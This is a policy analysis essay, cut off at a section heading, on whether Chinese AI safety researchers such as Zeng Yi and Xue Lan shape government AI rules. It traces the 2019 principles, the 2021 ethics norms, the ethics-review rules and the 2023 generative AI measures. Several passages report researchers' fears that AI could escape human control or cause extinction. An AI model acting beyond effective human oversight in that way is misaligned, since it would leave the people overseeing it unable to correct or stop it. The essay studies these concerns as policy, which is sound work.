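# Do Beijing's AI safety researchers shape Chinese government AI policy?

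## The question, the people and how advice reaches Chinese policy

Beijing's AI safety researchers are a small group of scientists and policy scholars who warn in public that advanced AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the technology. They work mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's national research body; Tsinghua University; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory; and Concordia AI, a private organisation that hosts discussions of AI safety. "Beijing" here means the city, not the government. Some of the researchers advise the government, and outside observers disagree about whether their advice makes any difference.

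The government's binding AI rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. They mostly serve its own goal of content security, which means keeping AI outputs within the party's limits on political and social speech. The government also wants economic growth, which pushes it toward looser rules. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle since 2017 in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind.

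Catastrophic risk has no obvious place in that cycle. Yet in September 2026 a state standards body, guided by China's internet regulator, published a framework warning that AI might develop in ways people can neither anticipate nor control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The question is how such a warning gets into an official text, and whether the researchers had anything to do with it. Seven episodes between 2019 and 2026 are relevant to the answer.

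### Three readings

One view is that the researchers have real influence on policy. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that safety had become a higher priority for China's leaders, though it remained tied up with geopolitical competition and the push for better technology. If the researchers caused that change, their ideas should appear first in their own papers and speeches, then in official texts in recognisably similar wording, after passing through bodies on which the researchers sit. The resulting policy should also require someone to act differently. For example, a company might have to test a model it would otherwise have released untested, or a regulator might gain the power to hold a model back.

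A more skeptical view is that the researchers mainly represent China abroad. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They concluded that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. If that holds more widely, we would expect to see the researchers at the United Nations, at summits and in English-language newspapers, especially around diplomatic events, and to see domestic rules that don't restrict the most capable models.

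Alternatively, the party may simply tolerate the researchers. In that case, their laboratories, papers and conferences would continue and officials would occasionally borrow a phrase, but no obligations would follow. The party would put growth first when it conflicted with safety. Singer and colleagues give this reading some support too, since they describe the CnAISDA group as part of a minority in a policy landscape still focused on development and competitiveness.

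These readings can overlap. A scholar whom the government needs for foreign meetings gains standing at home, and the CnAISDA study treats this as the researchers' best route to domestic policy. So evidence that they represent China abroad does not show that they lack influence. The dispute is over what that role leads to at home. In June 2025, Singer and his co-authors still considered it an open question whether the group could turn its political capital into changes in domestic policy.

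### The researchers and their posts

Six people recur in the episodes from 2019 onwards. Most of the details below come from the CnAISDA study. A profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), *Yi ZENG* (2025), also lists Zeng Yi's positions.

| Person | Main post | Tie to government |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Member of the national AI governance committee |
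| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Has chaired the same committee; outside adviser to the State Council |
| Andrew Yao | Head of Tsinghua's College of AI; winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour | Public letter of praise from Xi Jinping |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
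| Huang Tiejun | Computer scientist at Peking University who has led BAAI | Through BAAI, which the state backs |
| Brian Tse | Founder of Concordia AI | None by post |

Several of them have given strong public warnings about AI. Zeng signed the 2023 statement of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has also briefed the UN Security Council. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a state-backed event, that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that it would eliminate humans unless they acted. Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* about extreme AI risks, including an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. Fu is a former diplomat, and her centre has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and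 national security.

Five of the six work for state or state-backed institutions, so the label "state employee" separates them only from Tse. It does tell one something about limits. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national ones. But a professor's salary brings no voice in policy. An appointment as an adviser might, and among the six Xue and Zeng have the clearest one, on a committee that the science ministry set up in 2019 and that has drafted ethics documents. (English translators render its name in several ways, which can make one committee look like three.)

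The table above lists no comparable seat for Yao or Fu. Yao's standing rests on his prestige and his students, many of whom went on to prominent Chinese start-ups, and Fu's rests on a career at the top of the foreign ministry. Either kind of standing might count for more than a committee seat, though neither appears in a membership list.

The case for Huang's influence depends on his laboratory, BAAI, which tests models and runs a well-known yearly conference. BAAI is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, which makes it an awkward go-between with Washington, though Singapore has worked with it on adversarial testing. Tse's Concordia AI is outside the state system, so it has to work by convening meetings, publishing and persuading people who hold official posts. Kwan Yee Ng, a member of its staff, joined the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, the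 scientific review that the British government commissioned after its 2023 summit. Concordia's independence is limited, however, because an organisation in Beijing that works on a subject this close to state security needs the authorities to be at least indifferent to it.

### Who makes AI policy

The Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, sets direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into strategy, such as the 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, call such strategies "wish lists" and say the ministries, which have wide discretion, do the substantive drafting. In their account, from April 2025, neither Xi nor the party leadership seems to intervene in the specifics. By September 2026 Xi was discussing AI with Donald Trump in Washington, so the leadership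 may now take a closer interest in the details.

Four ministries matter most. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data and has written most of the binding AI rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses. Both usually favour looser rules than the CAC does. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, began coordinating AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared, but outsiders don't know how well this works. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sits below the CAC, and its experts turn general requirements into technical documents.

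According to Singer and Sheehan, the science ministry led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, the CAC dominated until late 2022, and the planning commission then gained influence. Xue and Zeng hold their advisory posts at the science ministry, so their formal access has been strongest at a body that lost the lead on AI just as China began to write binding rules.

### How advice travels, and how much of it outsiders can see

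Experts seldom start the policymaking process. In Sheehan's "policy funnel" model of Chinese AI regulation, think tanks, academics and government advisers make up one layer. The Carnegie Endowment's (2024) history of the deepfake rules shows what happens in that layer. Popular face-swap videos caught the attention of the public and then of regulators. Between 2017 and 2020, as concern moved through the bureaucracy, officials took stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical organisations to explore ways to regulate. These experts helped to shape the response after the videos had prompted officials to look for one.

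Expert committees are the most visible channel. The science ministry's committee mixes officials with scholars from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. There is another on the CAC's side, a committee on AI security governance that BAAI launched in October 2023 with the national computer emergency response centre, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. By 2025 it had members from 58 organisations. Outsiders can read the membership lists and whatever a committee publishes, but they cannot see who wrote which sentence, and with so many members the list alone is very little evidence of any one member's influence.

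Influence is somewhat easier to trace in standards, because Chinese standards usually name the organisations that drafted them. Scholars draft them alongside staff from companies such as SenseTime and Tencent, so any safety idea that survives has got through a process that includes people with commercial interests. Ministries also commission research reports from universities, hold public consultations and receive unsolicited drafts of laws. Officials do not usually explain which suggestions they took, but outsiders can compare a draft with the final text.

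The channel that may matter most is the internal report (*neican*, 内参), which is not public. Since the early 2010s the party has invited individual academics to submit these reports, which previously came mostly from its own staff and institutes. Zhao (2022), in *Dig Deep and Reach Wide*, reconstructed the system from interviews with six party officials, nine scholars and three university administrators. A scholar describes a problem and proposes a solution in a report of at most about 6,000 words. Editors in a party office select reports and rework them for an internal journal that goes to leaders. A leader who wants action writes a comment on the report, called a *pishi* (批示). According to the China Media Project's *Written Comments*, a *pishi* conveys the leader's attitude and may approve a course of action or name the officials who must handle the matter, which then takes priority.

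Universities submitted 8,166 reports in 2011 and 25,805 in 2019, and government bodies accepted nearly half on average. These counts come from a reporting system for the humanities and social sciences, so they probably miss much of what computer scientists send. One of Zhao's interviewees estimated that the party's central office receives tens of thousands of reports a year and that the "core leader" comments on a few hundred. Even a comment may achieve nothing. Another interviewee had submitted two reports that drew comments. One comment told a named department to deal with the problem, which led to a quick investigation. The other asked "relevant departments to study" the report and had little effect.

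Two features of this system make the AI researchers' influence hard to measure. First, the party classifies the reports, the editing and the comments, which is why Zhao calls the influence "hard to trace". Zeng or Xue could have changed a minister's mind in 2020 without any public sign of it. Second, the incentives make it hard to tell who influenced whom. Some institutions paid up to 100,000 yuan, about a year's salary for an academic in 2018, for a report that drew a comment from the Politburo's Standing Committee, and many count comments towards promotion. Zhao finds that scholars adjust their work to what leaders want to read, so when a researcher and an official voice the same worry, the researcher may have been following the official.

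Invited experts also lecture to the Politburo at its occasional study sessions, including those on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. State media publish a summary of Xi's remarks and usually the lecturer's name, but not the lecture itself.

### *Anquan* and loss of control

Even the published texts need careful reading, because their central word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security". Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that when Xi applies it to AI, he means national security as well as the proper working of a system. Laboratories such as BAAI and CAICT test whether a model produces outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image, and some of their tests check whether it could help a user make dangerous chemicals. Either kind of test could be called an *anquan* evaluation.

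Two publications from September 2026 show how widely the meanings of *anquan* can differ. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that the essay listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, Chen's main worries were hostile propaganda, foreign spying, cyberattacks and dependence on other countries' technology. The standards framework, with its warning about AI outrunning human control, came out the next day. Both texts concern AI *anquan*, but only the framework comes close to the researchers' subject. Counting official mentions of AI *anquan* would treat the two alike and greatly overstate how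 much the government shares the researchers' fears.

The researchers use "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) in a strong sense, to mean AI systems acting beyond effective human oversight, in the worst case permanently. But *shikong* is also the everyday Chinese word for what happens to a skidding car, and Chinese documents use it in a weaker sense for operational failures that engineers can stop and repair. The related phrase "human control" is also ambiguous. Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). He could have been referring to runaway systems, to the party's older insistence that no technology should escape its authority, or to both.

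### Five checks

Since so much of the process is hidden, a claim that the researchers changed a policy has to survive several separate questions:

- Access: did the researcher have a formal role in the body that produced the text?
- Timing: did the researcher voice the idea before officials did?
- Wording: does the official text contain the idea in a recognisable form, and in the researcher's sense of the words?
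- Other explanations: could foreign debate, an incident or the security services account for the text without the researcher?
- Consequence: did anything bind anyone?

In his speech to the Politburo in October 2018, Xi already called for research into AI's potential risks and wanted the technology to be "safe, reliable and controllable". This makes timing hard to establish, because any later document that repeats the phrase may be following Xi, whoever drafted it.

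Foreign debate is the most difficult rival explanation, because it reaches Chinese readers without help from anyone in Beijing. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, and found that 85% summarised the essays neutrally. Two of the essays, "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably had more than a million Chinese readers each. An official who worries about losing control of AI in 2026 may have picked up the worry by reading online. This weakens claims that the researchers influenced recent documents more than it weakens such claims about documents from 2019 or 2021, when far less of this writing was in circulation. But a foreign idea may well have reached officials through the researchers, since Qiao-Franco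 and van Beek note that Chinese academics meet foreign counterparts more often than officials do.

How much it matters that researchers shaped a Chinese rule depends on how binding the rule is. Companies can be fined for breaking a CAC regulation. A TC260 standard is formally voluntary, but it can be binding in practice because companies may follow it closely when they need the CAC's approval to launch a service. A framework or a statement of principles isn't binding unless a ministry later builds on it.

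If an official text uses *shikong* only for equipment faults, that text is no evidence that the researchers' idea was adopted, however many of them sat on the committee. A lack of visible access is much weaker evidence against their influence, because they could have advised through classified reports. The public record can therefore show that a particular claim of influence is unfounded, but not that the researchers had no influence.

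## The ethics documents of 2019 and 2021

In the earliest case, the researchers Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Huang Tiejun sat on the expert committee that drafted national AI principles for the science ministry in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. Zeng had also led the drafting of a similar text at BAAI shortly before the 2019 principles. If committee membership is enough to change policy, the effect should be easy to see in these two documents.

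BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. The ministry's committee published eight governance principles about three weeks later, and the longer Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence in September 2021. The Ethical Norms include a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan considers that phrase the first hint that concerns about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) were entering Chinese policy.

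### Who drafted them

In its *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence names Zeng as lead drafter and gives the release date as 25 May 2019. Tsinghua, Peking University and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the 15 principles the same day. The principles were a laboratory's proposal, so they were not binding. Zeng presented them partly as a message to foreigners, saying in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) that they showed "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society".

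The science ministry had set up its national committee a few months before. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates this to February, while *Translation* (2019), from the American think tank New America, dates it to March. New America lists seven members, five of them academics: Xue, who was the chair, Zeng, Huang and two scholars from Shanghai universities. The other two came from the retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. Lecture slides from TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, add the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Li Meng, an official of the science ministry. New America mentions Lee only as someone who reportedly sent in written recommendations. Whether Li was a member matters more than whether Lee was, because an official on the committee could have steered the drafting.

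The public record is clearer about Zeng's drafting than about Xue's. A biography of Zeng at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, describes him as "one of the main drafters" of the 2019 national principles. Academics usually supply their own biographies, so this is probably Zeng's own account, though his seat on the committee makes it plausible. Xue chaired the committee and explained that its purpose was to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation, but no comparable record connects him to particular wording. The committee signed the 2021 norms collectively, so the phrase on human control has no named author.

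BAAI and the committee were probably drafting their principles at the same time, since the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said in May 2019 that the committee was already drafting. Zeng worked on both texts, so ideas could have passed in either direction. His role and the short gap between the two texts therefore don't establish that the June 2019 principles were BAAI's text in official form.

### What carried over and what dropped out

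| | Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | Governance principles (June 2019) | Ethical Norms (September 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "controllability of AI systems" | "Secure/safe and controllable" systems | AI "always under human control" |
| Long-term risk | Research on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Research on future risks from "increasingly advanced AI" | Assessment of potential risks; no mention of more advanced AI |
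| Rivalry | Avoid a "malicious AI race" | International cooperation; no mention of a race | International cooperation; no mention of a race |
| Development | Governance should not hinder "proper utilization" | "innovative and orderly development" | "healthy AI development" |

The wording on long-term risk became weaker over these 28 months, even though the wording on human control became stronger. Zeng's text named artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The June principles kept the request for continued research but replaced both terms with a vaguer one, literally "more advanced AI of the future" in the Chinese version reprinted by Sun Yat-sen University (2024). The 2021 norms dropped that phrase too. Under Article 8, managers should assess potential risks, monitor them and set up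 early warning, but none of the 25 articles distinguishes future systems from present ones.

The researchers remained interested in the subject. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese scientists' concern about advanced AI to a small group in the late 2010s, which fits the date of the superintelligence clause. In 2021 Gao Wen, a Peking University dean who had lectured to the Politburo, co-wrote a paper on AGI arguing that a system able to improve itself repeatedly would bring catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. The committee therefore had language for describing severe risk in 2021, but its members either chose not to use it or could not get it approved.

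China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), said that the drafters of its AI ethics norms had taken account of public concern about privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness, a list that did not include catastrophe. Under the norms, people should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks, which suggests that the committee was not trying to raise an alarm.

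Zeng's own text already included a warning against governance that hinders AI's proper use, so officials did not need to add the concern for development. Xue gave a similar justification for the 2021 norms in an interview on Schwarzman College's *薛澜* page. He said small problems can pile up until all of society opposes a technology and its development stops. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that move AI forward together. Xue was arguing for safety as a condition of growth, which a ministry responsible for promoting AI could easily accept. His argument differs greatly from the warning about irreversible loss of control that he later signed with foreign scientists.

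### "Always under human control"

In the Chinese text, the phrase about keeping AI under human control is the last clause of a long sentence about people's choices. People may refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction at any time and stop a system at any time, and so AI stays under human control. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that many analysts use, makes the clause a separate sentence. In English it therefore reads like a separate and more dramatic command, and it sounds like a response to the fear of runaway AI.

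Other articles support the modest reading. Article 12 lists controllability as one of several technical qualities, alongside transparency and resilience. Under Article 17, suppliers should prevent systemic faults, which are ordinary operational failures, and be ready to help others intervene in a system. The word *shikong* (loss of control) does not appear in the norms.

Sheehan's reading still has some merit. Party leaders had long wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and the preamble of the June 2019 principles repeats that formula. Sheehan thinks leaders used it to mean national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. In that sense, an AI system is controllable if China does not depend on foreigners for it. The 2021 phrase is about people controlling machines, whoever owns them. The right to stop a system at any time also directly addresses the researchers'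 fear of systems that people could no longer stop. The committee may have had both meanings in mind, or its members may have had different ones.

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for keeping AI under human control, which Sheehan links to the 2021 norms. The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, also borrows a formula from the first of the committee's 2019 principles, that the goal of AI development is to enhance humanity's common well-being, on the premise of safeguarding social security and respecting human rights. The two overlaps are unlikely to be a coincidence, and they are the best evidence in this case that the committee's words reached China's top leaders.

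It is less clear that the committee's ideas carried over along with its wording. Whoever drafted the initiative needed uncontroversial language on AI ethics, and the science ministry had already published some, so reusing it would have made sense even to a drafter who had never heard of the researchers. The initiative was also a proposal to other governments. The borrowing therefore fits two views at least equally well: that the researchers mainly help China present itself abroad, and that they shape policy at home.

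### From norms to ethics review

The 2021 norms had no legal force. As CSET noted, the committee did not specify any enforcement or punishments. On paper, the norms cover everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, including the officials who write AI policy and allocate money for it. The committee made itself responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their implementation. Under article 24, ministries, companies and universities "may" write more specific rules based on the norms, but they are not required to.

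Binding requirements came later, through rules for ethics review. Under these rules an institution has to submit a research project to a panel, which can approve it, send it back or reject it. This system seems to have originated separately from the committee's norms, because the science ministry's department for supervision and research integrity published a draft policy on the ethics of all scientific research on 28 July 2021, two months before the norms came out. According to CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), the draft called for reviews of research that might endanger human life, social stability, privacy or the environment. The party and the State Council issued the final version in March 2022. In September 2023 the science ministry and nine other departments set out who must conduct reviews and how.

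On 3 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued rules specific to AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) has a full translation. Universities, research institutes and companies that work on AI must set up ethics committees. The person in charge of a project that may pose ethical risks must submit the technical plan, data sources, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members review the submission and normally decide within 30 days. The committee reviews approved projects again, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. Offenders face penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and science.

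This does make people act differently, which the 2021 norms could not. But it would be a weak check on a company building a frontier model, since the reviewers normally sit on the company's own committee. A second review by outside experts is compulsory for three kinds of project:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to sway public opinion or mobilise people
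- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that pose risks to safety or health

Only the item on autonomous systems is close to what the researchers fear, and it applies according to where a system operates rather than how capable it is. The item on public opinion is about content security. Companies can also skip the outside review if they already register a generative AI service under other rules that make ethics a condition of approval.

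Officials narrowed the rules in another way during drafting. The draft of August 2025, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required applicants to assess the risks of a system's "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final version requires them to assess only the risks of its expected application. This was a significant loss because misuse is one of the two main routes to catastrophe that the researchers describe, but no public source explains who wanted the change.

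Some of the committee's vocabulary probably reached these binding rules. Article 3 of the Chinese text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists seven principles. Most, such as fairness and reasonable control of risk, would suit a medical trial equally well. But two, protecting privacy and security (保护隐私安全) and ensuring controllability and trustworthiness (确保可控可信), match headings in the 2021 norms character for character. The test that reviewers apply, however, omits the call to keep AI always under human control. Reviewers ask whether a system is robust, whether its users can control and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

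In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology traces the rules to the 2022 policy, the 2023 measures and a party meeting in July 2024, and mentions neither the committee nor the 2021 norms. It gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of the growing risks. A trial programme followed in May 2026, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gave discrimination and users' emotional dependence on AI as reasons for it.

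### Where the committee stands now

Under the 2026 rules, the industry ministry has taken over the lead on AI ethics from the science ministry, which created the expert committee and still coordinates research ethics in general. The industry ministry also interprets the rules, and the committee has no task in them. Zeng's SCAI biography still listed him as a member of the committee in April 2025, so it had probably not disbanded by then, but the listing does not show that the committee meets or that any ministry asks for its advice.

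Zeng may have a more useful position on another committee. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as a member of the AI ethics sub-committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. That position would bring him closer to the review system than the older committee does. The profile is undated, so it does not show whether he was a member while officials were drafting the 2023 or 2026 rules.

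Similar ideas appear in guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications that TC260, the CAC's standards committee, released in May 2026. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that Tsinghua helped to draft them, along with Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a state standards institute. The drafters wrote that leadership over AI applications "belongs to humans", and asked for mechanisms of human control and emergency intervention at key stages. Two of their principles, agile co-governance and inclusive sharing, closely resemble headings from 2019. TC260 calls the guidelines a reference document, so companies can ignore them without penalty. Tsinghua is a very large university, so its involvement does not mean that Xue or his institute took part.

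### Was China matching the OECD and the EU?

Foreign principles could instead explain all this drafting. According to TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019), the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, released its AI principles on 22 May 2019, three days before Zeng's text. Packt Hub, a technology site, noted at the time that an EU expert group had already published guidelines that year. Google had issued principles in June 2018, twelve days after the head of Baidu, the Chinese search company, discussed his company's. A government that wanted a say in global rules had good reason to write its own principles.

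This accounts for the rush of texts in the spring of 2019 and for the emphasis that both Zeng and Xue put on international cooperation. It probably also explains the common headings on fairness, privacy and accountability. It doesn't mean that the drafters were responding to the OECD in particular, since three days is too short to write 15 principles and collect endorsements from several universities, and the committee was already at work before the OECD finished.

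Zeng's own interests explain the clause on superintelligence better than a wish to match foreign principles does. His Leverhulme Centre biography describes his work on a brain-inspired network intended to lead towards AGI. A government could look responsible without mentioning superintelligence, as the committee's milder wording a few weeks later suggests. The 2021 norms are also hard to explain as imitation, because they came more than two years after the OECD's principles and the committee presented them as a way of putting its own 2019 principles into practice. Some ideas may still have come from foreign frameworks. Geopolitechs finds the 2026 review criteria broadly in line with those of the OECD and EU, but with more weight on controllability and risk prevention.

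### The five checks

The researchers' access is documented as well as it can be without minutes of the meetings. The timing supports their influence on superintelligence, which Zeng raised in 2019, but not on controllability or research into AI's risks, because Xi had already called for both in October 2018. The evidence from wording is mixed. Superintelligence disappeared from the official texts within a month, but the official language on human control gained a phrase that could express the researchers' meaning and that Xi later used. Foreign examples explain why the government wanted ethics documents better than they explain why those two ideas appeared in them.

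The case for the researchers' influence is weakest on practical effects. The norms were not binding, and the binding rules for companies came from other officials, mostly for other reasons. The committee's members probably gave the state a phrase that its leaders found useful, but when ministries wrote rules with penalties, they asked only whether users could control a system's basic operation.

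## The 2023 generative AI rules and the unfinished AI Law

The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are a better test of whether outside experts can change Chinese law than the 2021 ethics norms, which were not binding. The CAC published a draft on 11 April, took public comments until 10 May, and issued the final text with six other agencies in July. The measures took effect on 15 August as China's first binding regulation on generative AI. They were the most important of the country's early rules for general-purpose AI, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

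The two texts differ a great deal, and many of the people who wanted changes published their requests. Experts probably did change this binding rule, but most of those on record were law professors who wanted it to be looser.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The legal researchers Sun and Zeng (2023) set out the draft's duties article by article in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, then compared the draft with the final text in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The law firm Cooley (2023) noticed that the CAC had also dropped the real-name requirement.

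| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Services for "the public", a term left undefined | Exempts organisations that do not offer a service to the public in China |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must "take effective measures to improve" its quality |
| False output | Providers must prevent it | Providers must reduce harmful false information |
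| Banned content | Filter it, and stop the model from producing it again within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it; no deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every service, before launch | Only services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users | Real names required; profiling banned | Neither clause remains |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | Suspension; no fines under the measures themselves |
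| Issuing body | The CAC alone | The CAC and six other agencies |

The draft's rule on training data was close to impossible to obey, because developers train chatbots on enormous quantities of internet text and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true and objective. The three-month deadline would have been expensive, since companies would have had to keep retraining models outside their normal development cycles, including old versions they still supported. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* judged this burden especially heavy for open-source developers. The final text also has three new articles on development, which provide for "tolerant and cautious" supervision and encourage shared computing power and public training data.

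A few changes tightened the rules. Sun and Zeng consider the inspection clause stricter because officials can now demand the training data and algorithms themselves, while the draft required only descriptions of them. The CAC can now have foreign services blocked, and users as well as companies must follow the content rules. These additions give the state more control over information. None of the changes concerns dangerous model capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

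The new exemption matters most for the researchers' concerns. A company can train a very capable model and use it internally without any assessment under these measures. Loss of control in the strong sense could begin at that stage, before the public can use the model. The draft was vague about in-house use and might have allowed some check on it, which the final text ruled out.

### Who asked for the changes

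Singer and Sheehan call the pushback against the draft unprecedented for China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published articles that proposed specific changes, and the final text reflected many of these proposals. China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* records some of their arguments. Wang Bin of Nankai University thought that rules imposed too early would keep the industry from maturing. Tian Ye of Tianjin University complained that the draft did not distinguish model developers from companies that build apps on their models. Zhang Ping of Peking University thought it impractical to expect developers to verify the accuracy of their data.

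The clearest match between a request and the final text concerns the security assessment. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting it to services that really could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and Article 17 does so. The scholars contributed this limit, but the phrase about public opinion came from older CAC rules.

Companies wanted looser rules too. Baidu, which had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft appeared, quietly lobbied for changes. Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi, SenseTime and research institutes tied to the industry ministry among those whose input appears to have shaped the revision. The law firm Han Kun (2023) published suggestions in May.

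Other parts of the government probably pushed in the same direction. The planning commission signed the final text second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Singer and Sheehan treat signature order as a partial measure of influence in the Chinese system. The China Project expected the science ministry, which also signed, to counterbalance the CAC's focus on security and information control.

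These officials had their own reasons to loosen the draft. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment was rising toward 21.3%, and American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. ChatGPT had also shown that Chinese companies were behind. The scholars may therefore have been asking for something the economic ministries already wanted, which weakens any claim that the scholars caused the general loosening. The ministries' motives do less to explain why the CAC made particular edits that scholars had proposed, such as the new limit on security assessments.

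There is better evidence of outside influence on two earlier CAC rules. For *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan spoke to advisers who had helped draft the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. They told him that a magazine exposé about food-delivery workers had led the drafters to add protections for them. The article, which went viral in September 2020, drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists. Sheehan also traced the term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfake" in the rules on AI-generated media, to a 2020 report by the internet company Tencent. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before that report. Tencent wanted a more neutral word, but the regulators also adopted its broad definition, so the rules may have ended up covering more of Tencent's products.

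Neither the sociologists nor Tencent needed a seat on an expert committee to influence the CAC. The sociologists benefited from public anger, to which the CAC is unusually sensitive because it monitors online discussion. Tencent offered a ready-made definition to officials who were already planning a rule. The researchers who warned of catastrophe had no story like the delivery workers' to bring to the CAC in spring 2023.

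### Where the safety researchers stood

China Policy reports the 2023 views of two of the six researchers, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun. Zeng wanted the industry to moderate its development and deepen its governance. He also thought companies and government agencies should set up committees on AI ethics and safety, and that research on testing should take priority over making AI more powerful. But he expected the significant risks to emerge decades later, and this view gave a regulator rushing to issue chatbot rules little reason to address them. China Policy mentions no formal comment from him on the draft.

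Huang, who led BAAI, wanted China to pool resources and build powerful models at home. The new articles on shared computing power and data fit his position much better than Zeng's. So the researchers were divided, even within the small circle around BAAI.

AI safety and ethics topped the agenda at BAAI's conference on 9–11 June, where speakers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI. The conference came too late to shape the main changes to the generative AI rules. The comment period had ended a month earlier, and the CAC had approved the final text internally on 23 May, though the six other agencies may still have made small changes.

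The best-known advocate of stricter rules was Fang Binxing, whom Chinese commentators call the father of the country's internet censorship system. He had a different worry, that AI could manipulate its users and so threaten the state. This is a content security concern, and the CAC kept its content rules while relaxing much else.

The researchers could have advised the CAC in private. According to Sheehan, the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it, and it does not always publish their names. Which experts it consults depends partly on which of its bureaus leads the drafting. The Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau appears to have drafted the generative AI rules, while a legal bureau appears to have drafted the two earlier ones. Zeng and Xue Lan also advised the science ministry, which gave them another possible way to influence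 the rules. Any private advice on catastrophic risk had no visible effect on the final measures, which contain no test for dangerous capabilities.

### What the security assessment tests

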